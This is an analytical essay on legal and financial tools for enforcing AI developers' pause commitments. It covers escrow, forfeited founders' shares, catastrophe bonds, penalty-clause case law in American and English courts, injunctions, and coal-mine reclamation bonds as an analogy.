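With escrow, the developer would transfer the $1 billion to a bank before any test triggered a pause. The bank would hold it in a safe investment, such as short-term government debt, and the developer would normally receive the interest. If the money earned 4% there and would have earned 15% in the business, escrow would cost the developer $110 million a year, or 11 times the fee for the bond. In return, the fund's payment wouldn't depend on whether the developer or a surety could pay.

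Escrow agents release money when they receive the documents listed in the agreement, usually an instruction signed by both sides or an arbitrator's final decision. They don't investigate breaches themselves. The parties also have to agree on what happens if no document arrives. If the money goes back to the developer on a fixed date, the developer gains by obstructing inspectors until then. Holding the money until the tester certifies that the developer kept the pause is better security, because it gives the developer a reason to open its records. The developer would want a right to appeal if the tester unreasonably withheld the certificate.

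Deciding what should count as proof is harder. *OVIG* (2026) describes a deposit scheme for companies that train models for others. The model's owner puts the fee in escrow, and the trainer posts a deposit. A committee then checks a sample of the training process. If every part of the sample passes, the trainer receives the fee and gets its deposit back. Otherwise, it loses the fee and some or all of the deposit. When the chance of detection is high enough, the parties can choose a fee and deposit that make cheating unprofitable.

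A pause requires proof that training did not happen. Inspectors who check samples from one training run can't rule out another run in a data centre they don't know about. Even in the data centres they know about, they would have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted safety work.

A stricter duty would be easier to check. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run finished models for outside customers (inference). An escrow agreement could use the same rule. Inspectors would compare the capacity of the developer's chips with the computing it did for customers, and a large gap would suggest a breach. However, the rule would also stop safety research that needs computing power.

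Without a clear rule, the arbitrator would face disputes like the one described in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Google had promised new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When Model Republic asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, the company answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. No independent body could settle the matter before release. If $1 billion had depended on the answer, good lawyers could have argued either side.

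If the developer forfeited $20 million a day, the escrow account would be empty after 50 days, and the fund would have to sue for anything more. Forfeiting the whole sum on the first day would leave the developer with no further security to lose by continuing. A large first payment followed by smaller daily ones would be a reasonable compromise.

Any money forfeited would come from the company, so its shareholders would bear the loss in proportion to their holdings. The executives who decided to resume training would lose money only through their own shares. If their holdings were small, they might care more about winning the AI race than about the forfeited money.

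### Shares in escrow

A stake of founders' shares would put the loss on the people with the most influence over the decision. The founders would have to sign their own agreement, because they own the shares and the company doesn't. They would transfer the shares to an escrow agent, probably keep their votes and dividends, and get the shares back when the covenant ended. If the arbitrator found a breach, the agent would transfer the shares to the neutral fund instead.

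The founders of a leading developer could post a very large stake. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 listing price. Their whole holding was therefore worth about $140 billion. The company's filing describes the pledges as revocable and not legally binding. The cofounders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year, but they don't forfeit the shares if Anthropic breaks a promise.

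A founder who already plans to give away 80% of her shares loses little if a breach sends some of them to a charity she likes. The stake would be more effective if it came from the remaining 20%, worth about $28 billion across the seven cofounders, or went to a recipient they would not have chosen. Cancelling the forfeited shares would be worse, because every other shareholder would then own a slightly larger part of the company and so profit from the breach.

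Founders also leave, and if their shares stayed in escrow, they could forfeit them over a decision they had no part in, while their successors might have nothing at stake. The covenant could require each new chief executive to post shares, though someone hired from outside might not have many.

The company could instead give the neutral fund a warrant, which is a right to buy new shares at a set price, in this case almost nothing. The fund could use the warrant only after the arbitrator found a breach of the pause, and the warrant would expire when the covenant ended.

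The company would pay no cash, but its existing owners would hold a smaller share of it. If it had 100 shares and issued 25 more to the fund, the original owners' stake would fall from 100% to 80%. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, so new shares amounting to 2% of the enlarged company would have been worth about $30 billion, far more than most companies could raise in cash for this purpose. American stock exchanges generally require a shareholder vote before a listed company issues 20% or more of its stock below the market price, so shareholders could block a very large warrant.

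Anthropic already has a plan that links share transfers to a measurable event. It put 5% of its shares in a Public Benefit Fund, and Canelakes reports that Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in value above a baseline. But the board doesn't have to do so, and Anthropic wholly owns the fund. A warrant that secured a pause would have to bind the board and belong to an outsider. The outsider would gain billions from a finding of breach, so it should have no say in choosing the arbitrator.

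Shares can carry votes, which gives them one advantage over cash. If founders forfeited enough voting shares to an independent trust, the trust could help replace the board and stop the training. Founders may fear losing control of the company more than losing money.

But the value of shares is unpredictable. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $87.64 on the third. A stake of 100 million shares would have shrunk from about $11.2 billion to $8.8 billion. It could shrink again if a failed safety test alarmed investors just as the pause began, but it would grow if breaking the pause made the company more valuable. A founder who forfeited a tenth of her shares would still gain if the breach raised the price of the rest by more than about 11%.

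### Escrow between states

The most detailed discussion of escrow for an AI commitment concerns a commitment by a government. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a future in which the United States has much more powerful AI than its adversaries. An adversary that feared for its survival might attack first. To prevent this, the United States could try to convince its adversaries that it would not use AI to destroy them.

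Words alone are not very convincing, so Patell and Guest look at costly signals, which are actions that support a promise by imposing a cost on whoever makes it. They describe four kinds:

- **Tying hands** costs something only if the promisor breaks its word. The standard example is a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. A performance bond and a warrant for new shares also belong here, apart from the fees.
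- **Sunk costs** are due immediately, whatever the promisor does later. Part of the cost of mobilising troops in a crisis is of this kind.
- **Instalment costs** are due later, again whatever the promisor does. An example is the upkeep of a military base in an ally's country.
- **Reducible costs** are due immediately, but the promisor can recover some or all of them by behaving in a certain way. Money or shares in escrow are of this kind.

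Patell and Guest think that sunk and instalment costs would do little to show restraint. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, so it would willingly incur them too. For similar reasons, a developer's spending on safety research is weak evidence that it will keep a pause. Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 staff to safety work won't increase what the company would lose by breaking a later pause, though the decision may well have been sincere.

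They consider reducible costs more promising, because these don't depend on voters or foreign governments to punish a broken promise. The United States could place money, other assets or computing resources with a third party, and would lose them if it broke its commitment. But two problems affect every kind of costly signal.

The power shift problem is that a stake which seems large today may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made much richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that new leaders may take over, or the old ones may change their minds once they have the power to dominate others.

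Both problems apply to companies. A developer might post $1 billion when that is a substantial part of its revenue, then face a pause when a few weeks' lead is worth $50 billion. Shares are better security than cash in this case because their value rises with the company's. Companies also change their intentions, as Anthropic did when it dropped its original pause commitment less than two and a half years after making it. Escrow would have helped because new management or a new policy wouldn't entitle the company to take the money back.

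Patell and Guest then raise three difficulties with escrow in particular. One is when to return the stake. If the United States got its money back on a fixed date, it could behave well until then and attack the next day. They suggest a stake that the country could use while still at risk of losing it. For example, it could house AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it had little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Another option is to return the stake only long after the country reaches some milestone in AI, which would give its adversaries time to catch up or negotiate.

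This is less of a problem for a developer, whose duty to pause ends when its safeguards work, so the money can then be returned without defeating the purpose. But the covenant has to keep the stake in place until a trigger occurs, which might take years, and a developer will resist locking up cash for that long.

A developer could also solve this by placing some of its own chips with an independent data centre operator, which would cut off access if the arbitrator found a breach. This would also reduce the computing power available for the forbidden training. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes something similar for AI agents, which would deposit computing time and lose it if they violated a contract, but leaves the detailed design to future work. However, many developers rent much of their computing power and can't forfeit chips that belong to someone else. The host government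 might also seize chips held abroad for its own use.

It is also hard to decide how much to post. Patell and Guest warn that a politically acceptable amount might be too small to deter an aggressive government, especially once AI has made it rich. They suggest raising the stake over time or using assets that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Companies present the same problem, since the amount a board would accept may be much less than the value of a lead in AI.

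Finally, a country with powerful AI might take its assets back by force. Patell and Guest partially answer this by suggesting that the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack, so the country would have to strike its adversary and the holder at the same time. A company is in a weaker position because it has to obey courts. Realistically, it could only ask a judge to block the payment or persuade the beneficiary to give up its claim.

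### Bonds and liability pools that pay after harm

Other financial arrangements proposed for AI would pay out when someone suffers harm, whether or not the developer has broken a promise. One is the catastrophe bond, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Unlike a performance bond, it is an investment. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes a version for AI developers. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them an annual return. If a defined disaster occurs, the investors lose their money, which goes towards covering the damage.

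The trigger could be a court judgment, a measurable event, or total losses across the industry. Developers with worse safety scores would pay more. The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year on average and would demand a total return of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could hold $350 million to $500 million.

These bonds would do little to enforce a pause. A developer that broke the pause would lose nothing if no disaster followed, and if a disaster did follow, the investors would lose their money. A related idea, the AI risk bond, would let each developer define the event that triggers payment. But if a developer chose its own breach of a pause as the trigger, the investors would be insuring the developer against the consequences of cheating.

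Liability law shifts more of the loss onto developers, but only up to the amount they can pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. No AI company could cover a loss as large as the pandemic's. He proposes that if one frontier developer caused more damage than it could pay for, the others would have to cover the rest, with riskier companies paying more.

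Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch its rivals. Friedman expects developers to negotiate safety agreements and suggests that the law creating the scheme could exempt these agreements from antitrust rules. This might make rivals more willing to sign a joint pause covenant and enforce it. But as he acknowledges, the scheme has little effect if courts rarely find developers liable.

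In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes charging developers before any harm occurs. Developers would have to join a government insurance programme and pay a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used and the estimated risk. The risk estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers, with payments designed to reward honest answers. The fees could help fund safety research.

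This makes dangerous training more expensive, which is closer to what a pause requires, but a developer could still go ahead by paying the fee. The fee scale would also stay fixed between surveys, perhaps for a year, so an alarming test result would not immediately raise the fee for the next run.

Liability is a weak substitute for a forfeitable stake. Suppose that breaking a pause would earn a developer $300 million and carry a one in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage. If the developer could pay at most $100 billion, its expected liability would be $100 million, so it would still expect to profit from breaking the pause. If it would also forfeit a $1 billion stake when someone proved the breach, and the chance of proof was 80%, its expected loss from the stake alone would be $800 million, whether or not a disaster followed.

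The case for liability is weakest for the worst disasters. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or collect. Trout notes that governments can't be held financially accountable for such a disaster either. But unlike a pause stake, liability for smaller disasters compensates victims even when the developer kept every promise and nobody had thought to test for the danger.

A campaign called Extinction Bounties would instead punish the dangerous conduct itself through fine-insured bounties, in which a person who exposes a violation receives the violator's fine and an insurer guarantees the payment. The campaign wants even an attempt to build unsafe AI to bankrupt the people responsible. That would require a new law, but a pause covenant could include a similar bounty. If a tenth of a forfeited $1 billion went to whoever proved the breach, an employee who knew about a hidden training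 run could earn $100 million by exposing it.

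## Which penalties and injunctions courts will enforce

If a developer agreed to pay $50 billion for training during a pause, then broke the agreement and challenged the payment as a penalty, a court applying the ordinary American rule would probably strike it out, even if an escrow agent already held the money. English courts would be more likely to enforce the clause, and Delaware courts enforce some forfeitures of shares without reviewing whether they are reasonable. An injunction against the training would avoid any dispute over the sum, but the counterparty would have to get one before the training finished.

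The penalty doctrine grew out of penal bonds, which English creditors often took by the early 16th century. A penal bond was a sealed promise to pay a fixed sum unless the signer performed some other duty. The creditor didn't have to prove a loss and could demand much more than he had lost. The common-law courts enforced these bonds as written, but the courts of equity, a separate system that softened harsh results, limited the creditor to his real loss plus interest and costs. Statutes of 1696 and 1705 extended that limit to the common-law courts, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi; ParkingEye Ltd v Beavis* (2015).

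The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American law that judges often follow, says in section 356 that a penal bond is unenforceable to the extent that it exceeds the loss caused by the breach. An on-demand bond might pay the beneficiary $50 billion quickly, but the developer could then sue to recover the excess.

### The American test

For ordinary contracts, section 356 allows an agreed sum only if it is reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is a little more favourable to the party claiming the money, because section 1671 of its Civil Code makes a sum in a commercial contract valid unless the other party shows that it was unreasonable when they signed. But the California Supreme Court held in *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998) that a sum is generally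 unenforceable if it bears no reasonable relationship to the range of losses the parties could have anticipated.

Judges apply these tests strictly even to large companies. *Lake River Corporation v. Carborundum Company* (Posner 1985), decided under Illinois law, concerned a contract for Lake River to bag an abrasive powder for Carborundum. Carborundum promised to send at least 22,500 tons over three years, or pay the full price of about $533,000 anyway. Lake River spent $89,000 on new equipment. Then demand for steel collapsed, Carborundum sent only 12,000 tons, and Lake River claimed the remaining $241,000.

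Posner calculated what Lake River would have gained from a breach at different times. Lake River expected a profit of $107,000 if both sides performed. If Carborundum had breached just after Lake River bought the equipment, Lake River would have made $444,000 for almost no work. At the time of the actual breach, the clause would have given it a total gain of $260,000. Because the formula always paid more than the real loss, Posner held that it was a penalty. Lake River could still recover its real loss, about $89,000 on his figures.

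Posner openly doubted the rule against enforcing penalties, even as he applied it. He wrote that agreeing to a penalty makes a company's promise more credible, and that courts have little reason to protect large corporations from their own bargains. The usual defence of the rule is that penalties prevent efficient breaches. If breaking a contract costs one side $12,000 and earns the other $20,000, both can come out ahead after compensation, but a $25,000 penalty would prevent the breach. Posner answered that competent parties can weigh that drawback before they sign.

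The efficiency argument is even weaker for a pause covenant, because it assumes that everyone the breach harms receives compensation. A developer that keeps training during a pause may endanger millions of people who have no claim under the contract. However, Posner felt bound to follow Illinois law despite his doubts, and a judge in a pause dispute would probably feel bound too.

Under *Lake River*, a daily rate is also safer than a large sum due on the first day followed by smaller daily ones. The large first payment would deter a developer from starting, but a developer that trained for an hour would then owe most of what it would owe for a month, and Posner treated a sum that ignores the gravity of the breach as a sign of a penalty.

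### Whose losses count

A $50 billion forfeiture has to bear some relation to what the counterparty loses from the breach. The bank that prepaid $12 million would be claiming more than 4,000 times what it paid. A lender with $10 billion at stake has a better case, but if the breach raised the chance of losing the entire loan by one percentage point, its expected loss would rise by only $100 million.

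A government can point to larger losses. If a breach carried a 1 in 320 chance of damage on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic (about $16 trillion), the expected damage would be $50 billion. A court would have to accept the probability, which nobody can measure well, and then count losses that fall mostly on citizens and businesses, although contract damages normally compensate only the party to the contract. The government's lawyers would do better to list the costs the treasury itself would bear, such as emergency care and lost taxes, though these would support a smaller sum.

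Most breaches would also cause no disaster. The Restatement's commentary says that a substantial agreed sum is unenforceable if it is clear that no loss occurred. The government could reply that being exposed to the risk of disaster was itself a loss, but that is a novel argument.

In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), the government lost a case of this kind over dried eggs. Under a wartime programme to feed Britain and the Soviet Union, a supplier promised to have the eggs inspected and ready by 18 May 1942. It finished the inspections by 22 May, before the government first asked for delivery on 26 May. The eggs shipped on time, but the government deducted 10 cents a pound for the late inspections, a total of $14,482.90 according to the lower court's ruling, *Priebe & Sons, Inc. v. United States* (Littleton, 1946).

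The US Supreme Court made the government pay back the money it had deducted. Justice Douglas reasoned that late inspection could not hurt the government if the eggs still arrived on time, so the deduction could serve only as "an added spur to performance", which courts don't enforce. A developer that broke a pause without harming anyone would argue that its clause was also only a spur. But the egg clause applied only where loss was impossible, and a broken pause might cause enormous loss. Douglas also wrote that agreed damages are particularly useful when losses are uncertain or unmeasurable, that courts should judge them as of the date of the contract, and that an actual loss smaller than the agreed sum doesn't invalidate them.

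Two earlier US Supreme Court decisions would help a government. In *Robinson v. United States* (1923), the court described daily charges for late construction as appropriate for "inducing due performance" as well as compensating for delay. In *United States v. Bethlehem Steel Co* (1907), a supplier had submitted several bids, with the highest price for the fastest delivery. The court held that judges could consult letters from the negotiations to decide whether deductions for delay were penalties.

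An agency could create similar evidence by asking a developer for two bids. If the developer bid $2 billion for its models without a pause covenant and $2.4 billion with one, and the agency chose the second bid, this would suggest the pause was worth at least $400 million to the agency. That figure would be far better than an unexplained number, though still less than a hundredth of $50 billion.

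### The English test and legitimate interests

English judges accept that a party may want a contract performed for reasons other than money. In *Clydebank Engineering Co v. Castaneda* (Casemine), a shipbuilder had promised the Spanish government £500 a week for each torpedo-boat destroyer that arrived late. The builder argued that warships earn nothing, and that the American navy would have sunk these with the rest of the Spanish fleet if they had arrived on time. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, enforced the payments.

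In *Dunlop v. New Garage* (1915), the House of Lords upheld a charge of £5 for every tyre that a dealer sold below the agreed price. One discounted tyre would barely hurt Dunlop, but widespread discounting could undermine its dealer system. Lord Dunedin asked whether such a sum was a genuine advance estimate of the loss, and for a century judges tended to treat his tests as a fixed set of rules.

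In *Makdessi* and *ParkingEye*, two appeals decided together in 2015, the UK Supreme Court replaced the earlier tests for a penalty. An agreed remedy is now a penalty if the detriment it imposes is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" that the innocent party has in performance.

Talal El Makdessi sold a controlling stake in a Middle Eastern advertising group to Cavendish and promised not to compete with it. If he broke that promise, he would lose the last two instalments of the price, and Cavendish could buy his remaining shares at a price that excluded goodwill, the value of the firm's reputation and relationships. He broke it, and the court upheld both consequences, although neither was an estimate of Cavendish's loss. Cavendish had a legitimate interest in his loyalty because the business depended on it, and the judges thought the parties were better placed than a court to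 decide what that loyalty was worth.

ParkingEye, which managed the car park at a retail park, charged Barry Beavis £85 for staying almost an hour beyond the two-hour limit. The UK Supreme Court enforced the charge by six to one because both the owners and ParkingEye had legitimate interests, the owners in keeping spaces free for shoppers and ParkingEye in income to run the scheme. But Gough Square Chambers' *Summary of Supreme Court Judgment* (2015) notes that punishing a breach is never a legitimate interest in itself.

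Public safety would very likely count as a government's legitimate interest under this test, since even the efficient use of a car park counted for its owners. A customer or investor would have to show how the pause protected its own business. A cyber insurer might be able to show this, but an advertising agency that uses a chatbot probably could not. A covenant that sends the money to a neutral fund is harder to justify, because the payment doesn't compensate the counterparty. The contract should explain why the counterparty wants the pause and why it chose not to profit from a breach.

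The size of the payment would still be a problem. The sum needed to deter a developer depends on what it gains by training, but a court will decide how much to enforce based on what the counterparty has at stake. When a few weeks' lead is worth tens of billions of dollars, an effective deterrent may be much larger than any sum a court will enforce.

A recent English case gives some idea of how high a default interest rate courts will enforce. In *Houssein v. London Credit*, a property company borrowed about £1.88 million (HFW's *English Court of Appeal upholds 4% monthly default interest introduction*) at 1% interest a month, rising to 4% on default (CMS's *Court of Appeal puts default interest rate clause to the test* (2024)). Compounded monthly, the higher rate comes to about 60% a year. The trial judge first held that the default rate was a penalty, but the Court of Appeal sent the question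 back in 2024 and upheld a second ruling, in the lender's favour, in 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Court of Appeal upholds decision on the enforceability of a default interest* (2026).

The same rates on a $10 billion loan would cost a developer an extra $300 million a month, a more serious threat than the quarter-point increase typical of loans tied to environmental targets. But the borrower in *Houssein* had failed to repay its lender. A developer that kept up its repayments and broke only a safety covenant could argue that the lender's interest was much weaker.

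Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models contracts in which an AI provider promises to pay if its system fails, as proof that its human experts can catch the system's errors. In the model, courts enforce a sum larger than compensation only if they see an interest that the larger sum protects. That interest exists only if the market already expects courts to enforce large sums, because otherwise the promise convinces no one and clients won't pay for the experts.

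On Bauer's figures for English law, expectations can therefore settle at either plain compensation or four times the actual loss. Expectations that start below about 1.8 times the loss fall towards compensation, and those that start above it rise towards four times. American law has no test of legitimate interest, so in the model expectations there always settle at compensation.

The model doesn't cover pauses, and Bauer knows of no court that has recognised the interest it assumes. Its figure of four comes from *Houssein*, where one interest rate was four times another. Bauer treats four as a multiple that a court allowed, so the true limit may be higher. If the limit were four times the loss, a $50 billion clause would be enforceable only if the loss were at least $12.5 billion. But the feedback he describes is plausible, because if a court struck out an extravagant pause clause, later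 counterparties might stop asking for moderate ones.

American parties can choose English law for their contract, or German law, under which merchants generally can't ask a judge to reduce a penalty they negotiated. This might not help, because an American court can refuse to apply foreign law that conflicts with a fundamental policy of the state most closely connected to the contract.

### Forfeited shares in Delaware

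Delaware judges have been much more willing to enforce a forfeiture when someone never had an unconditional right to the money. Six partners left Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm, for competitors. Their partnership agreement let the firm withhold payments from partners who did this, and it kept $9 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Delaware Court Weighs Free Market, Clawbacks in Noncompete Pacts*. A lower court called this an unreasonable restraint of trade, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed in January 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Forfeiture-for-Competition Provision in Limited Partnership Agreement* (2024). Traynor opened the ruling, *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie*, by saying that Delaware's courts hold freedom of contract in high, perhaps "reverential", regard.

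The court reasoned that staying away from competitors was a condition of being paid. A partner who joined one had failed to meet that condition, so withholding the payment was not a remedy for breach. The rules on penalties did not apply, because they govern damages agreed as a remedy for breach.

In December 2024 the Delaware court extended this reasoning to shares that an employee had already received and sold. *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (Seitz, 2024) concerned a plant manager at a car-parts company who earned $109,000 a year and had agreed to give up his share awards if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving. He did so, and LKQ demanded eight years of proceeds from the shares, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The court held that such terms don't need to be reasonable, and the federal Seventh Circuit then applied that ruling to Rutledge's case.

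A pause covenant could use the same structure. The developer would award its founders new shares, which they would keep only if it did not continue training during a pause. At Anthropic's listing price, the cofounders' existing shares were worth about $140 billion, so an award of $50 billion would be huge but conceivable. Forfeiture of shares that founders have owned for years would be harder to defend, because putting those shares in escrow and losing them when the developer breaks a promise looks more like the old penal bond than the return of a conditional benefit.

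The Delaware cases also depend on the employee having a choice. Rutledge decided to leave, and the court left open whether it would review an extreme clawback that gave an unsophisticated employee no real choice. AI founders have excellent lawyers, so they would struggle to claim they were unsophisticated. But a founder who opposed the training and lost the vote could argue that she did not choose the breach. To protect such founders, the award could let them keep their shares if they voted against the breach and reported it promptly.

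### How the wording changes the result

English courts draw a similar line between conditions and promises. HSF Kramer's *Supreme Court rewrites English law rule on penalties* (2015) explains that the penalty rule applies only to remedies for breach, so the result can depend on how the contract frames the duty. The judges treated Makdessi's lost instalments as a price adjustment because he earned the full price partly by not competing.

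A drafter could write the $50 billion stake in three ways:

> **Payment on breach.** The Developer will not train during a pause. If it does, it will pay $50 billion.
>
> **Conditional instalments.** The Investor will pay $5 billion after each of the next ten quarters, if the Tester certifies that the Developer did not train during a pause in that quarter.
>
> **Fee for an option.** The Developer may train during a pause if it first pays $50 billion.

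The first version is likely to be challenged. The second has a good chance of being enforced in England and Delaware, but the developer risks only the instalments it hasn't yet received, so the stake shrinks from $50 billion at the start to $5 billion in the final quarter. This version also requires an investor willing to supply the money.

The third version may escape the English rule because the developer never promises to pause. But training would then not breach the contract, so a court would have no reason to stop it, and the developer could train as long as it paid.

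American courts may also look past a clause's wording to its effect. In *Ridgley*, a lender charged six months' interest for early repayment, but waived the charge for borrowers who had never paid an instalment late. The California Supreme Court found that the charge really punished late instalments and refused to enforce it. A California judge might similarly see a $50 billion option that no developer would ever buy as a disguised penalty.

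The safest arrangement is probably two separate agreements. One would contain the promise to pause, a modest daily payment and a right to an injunction. The other would make the founders' awards conditional on the pause. LKQ used a similar arrangement with Rutledge, and keeping the agreements separate helped the company. The courts threw out his promise not to compete, which Illinois law governed, but not the forfeiture of his shares under Delaware law.

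### Sums set by statute

A legislature can set a sum without showing that it matches anyone's loss. In a dissent in *Priebe*, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that punishment through the courts is society's role and should not enrich a private party. When Congress lets a private plaintiff collect triple damages, it has decided that the punishment serves the public. The majority agreed that Congress could authorise penalties in government contracts, but wanted Congress to make that purpose plain.

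A 1902 law, which Justice Hugo Black cited in his own dissent, required contracts for government buildings to include agreed damages for delay and made those damages binding without proof of actual loss. Congress could pass a similar law requiring an agency to put a fixed sum for breaking a pause into every contract with a frontier developer.

Lawmakers can also require a bond and make the whole amount forfeit. In the 19th century, Rhode Island made a railway company post a $100,000 bond to guarantee that it would finish a line by a certain date. The company missed the deadline, and in *Clark v. Barnard* (1883) the US Supreme Court let the state keep all the money without proof of loss, because the bond was part of what the company gave in exchange for its rights. Congress could likewise require a bond from anyone who wanted permission to train a frontier model. The bond would be forfeit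 under the statute, so the court would not have to estimate a loss.

A company that breaks a Federal Trade Commission order owes civil penalties set by statute for each violation. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken a 2012 privacy order. A developer that accepted a pause as part of such an order would face these penalties, not only contract damages, if it broke the pause.

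The US Constitution's ban on excessive fines limits even penalties set by statute. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep the full $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare at an airport, because the forfeiture was grossly disproportionate to the offence. A developer would surely cite that case against a $50 billion fine, though the Court has never decided whether the ban protects companies.

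### Orders to stop training

Courts have long used injunctions to enforce negative covenants, which are promises not to do something. An injunction doesn't require anyone to put a price on the breach. In *Lumley v. Wagner* (1852), the soprano Johanna Wagner had promised to sing at one London theatre for three months and nowhere else without permission. A rival theatre then offered her more money. The judge said he could not make her sing, but he forbade her to sing for the rival. A promise not to train a model is also a negative covenant, and a court can enforce it without supervising any work.

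The duty to admit inspectors is a positive one, so enforcing it requires an order for specific performance. Judges are reluctant to order a company to carry out a long and complicated task, but opening records and data centres on stated dates is fairly simple.

American courts don't grant injunctions automatically. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required a plaintiff to show four things: that it had suffered irreparable harm, that money could not compensate for it, that the balance of hardships justified an order, and that the order would not harm the public interest. A customer with a refund clause would struggle to show the first two. A government worried about a biological weapon would find them easier to prove, and so would a rival that had kept its side of a lawful joint pause and was losing its market position.

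Contracts often say that a breach would cause irreparable harm, and Delaware's courts usually accept this. In 2012 they barred Martin Marietta, a building-materials company, for four months from pursuing a hostile takeover of its competitor Vulcan, because it had misused confidential information. The companies' agreement said that money would not be an adequate remedy, and the Delaware Supreme Court held that this was enough to establish irreparable harm. The precedent is encouraging because a court forced a large company to pause a major project.

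Other courts require evidence of irreparable harm even when the contract says a breach would cause it. In *Dominion Video v. EchoStar* (2004), a federal appeals court in Denver refused to treat such a clause as sufficient on its own. A pause covenant should therefore explain the harm. It should also state that the daily payment doesn't replace an injunction, because the developer could otherwise argue that the parties had already agreed that money was enough.

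The public interest could favour either side. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups wanted limits on the navy's use of sonar, which can injure whales. The US Supreme Court gave great weight to naval officers' views about training and removed the limits. If defence officials told a judge that a pause would help China, a private plaintiff would struggle to persuade the judge otherwise.

### Speed and contempt

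Training a frontier model may take only a few months, but a full trial often takes more than a year, so the counterparty would have to ask for interim relief. A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours. If the developer has no notice of the request, the order normally expires within 14 days, although the judge can extend it once for the same period. A preliminary injunction can last until trial, but it usually takes weeks to obtain because both sides submit evidence.

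Anthropic's 14-day wait would often be over before that hearing. A six-month pause is easier to protect, but even the Vulcan case, which the court expedited, took almost five months from the first filing to judgment. If the training has finished by then, the plaintiff can still ask the judge to forbid anyone to use the model. The covenant should therefore ban both the training and the use of any model trained in breach.

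A plaintiff must also usually post security to cover the developer's losses if the injunction turns out to have been wrongly granted. If a halt cost the developer $50 million a day and the hearing was 30 days away, a judge might ask for $1.5 billion. Few customers would risk that much. The developer could agree in the covenant to cap the security at a low amount, though a judge might not consider the cap binding.

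Federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. An order covering "models of similar capability" would probably be too vague. One that named particular data centres and limited the computing power used for training would be easier to obey and enforce.

If the developer defied the injunction, the judge could hold it in contempt. An injunction also binds officers who know about it, so an executive who ordered the training to continue could personally face a fine or jail. The penalty doctrine doesn't apply to these fines, because the court sets them and the parties didn't agree to them in advance.

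Fines for disobeying a court order can grow very quickly. In 2023, when Twitter was slow to hand over data from Donald Trump's account under a search warrant, a judge imposed a fine that started at $50,000 a day and doubled daily. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000. After 20 days, it would have owed more than $52 billion. An appeals court probably wouldn't have let the fine grow that far, but the threat was enough to make Twitter hand over the data quickly.

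When a court uses a civil fine to make a developer obey an order, the developer must be able to stop the fine by obeying. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a Virginia judge had issued a complicated order during a strike and announced a fixed fine for each future violation. The union came to owe $52 million of these fines to the state and two counties. The US Supreme Court held that the $52 million was a criminal punishment, which required a jury trial. A judge who wanted to halt a training run quickly would therefore do better to impose a fine that grew each day until the run stopped.

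## Coal mine reclamation bonds

Since Congress passed the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act in 1977, American coal companies have had to provide financial guarantees that they will reclaim the land they mine. Reclamation is expensive and means regrading the land, replanting it and keeping polluted water out of streams. When a company defaulted, regulators often had enough money to restore the land. The system came closest to failing where regulators had accepted a company's own promise to pay as the guarantee. Even a well-secured reclamation bond relies on someone else being able to restore the mine, whereas no one else can carry out an AI developer's pause.

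### How the bonds work

A company applying for a mining permit submits a plan for restoring the land. Once the regulator approves the application, the company must post a bond before it receives the permit. The U.S. Code's section *Performance bonds* requires the bond to cover the cost of finishing the plan if the regulator had to do the work itself. In 24 states the regulator is a state agency, which the federal Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement supervises.

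The bond amount depends on ordinary construction costs. The federal office asked for another $5.7 million for a mine on Navajo land, partly because the first estimate left out the cost of moving equipment to the site, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Wyoming cut another mine's bond by almost $35 million after fuel prices fell and the mine could share equipment with a neighbour.

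The regulator releases the bond in phases. If it holds $10 million, it can return $6 million once the company has filled the pit, regraded the land and controlled the drainage. It can return more when plants are growing, but must keep enough to pay someone else to replace them if they die. The company gets the rest after it has kept the plants alive for five years, or ten in dry areas. An AI developer could similarly recover part of its stake when its safeguards pass their tests, and the rest after inspectors have had time to look for hidden training.

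The Act allows four kinds of security:

- **Surety bonds.** A surety guarantees the work, and after a default it may restore the land itself if the regulator agrees.
- **Collateral bonds.** The company hands over cash, government bonds or a bank's letter of credit, or gives the regulator a claim on land.
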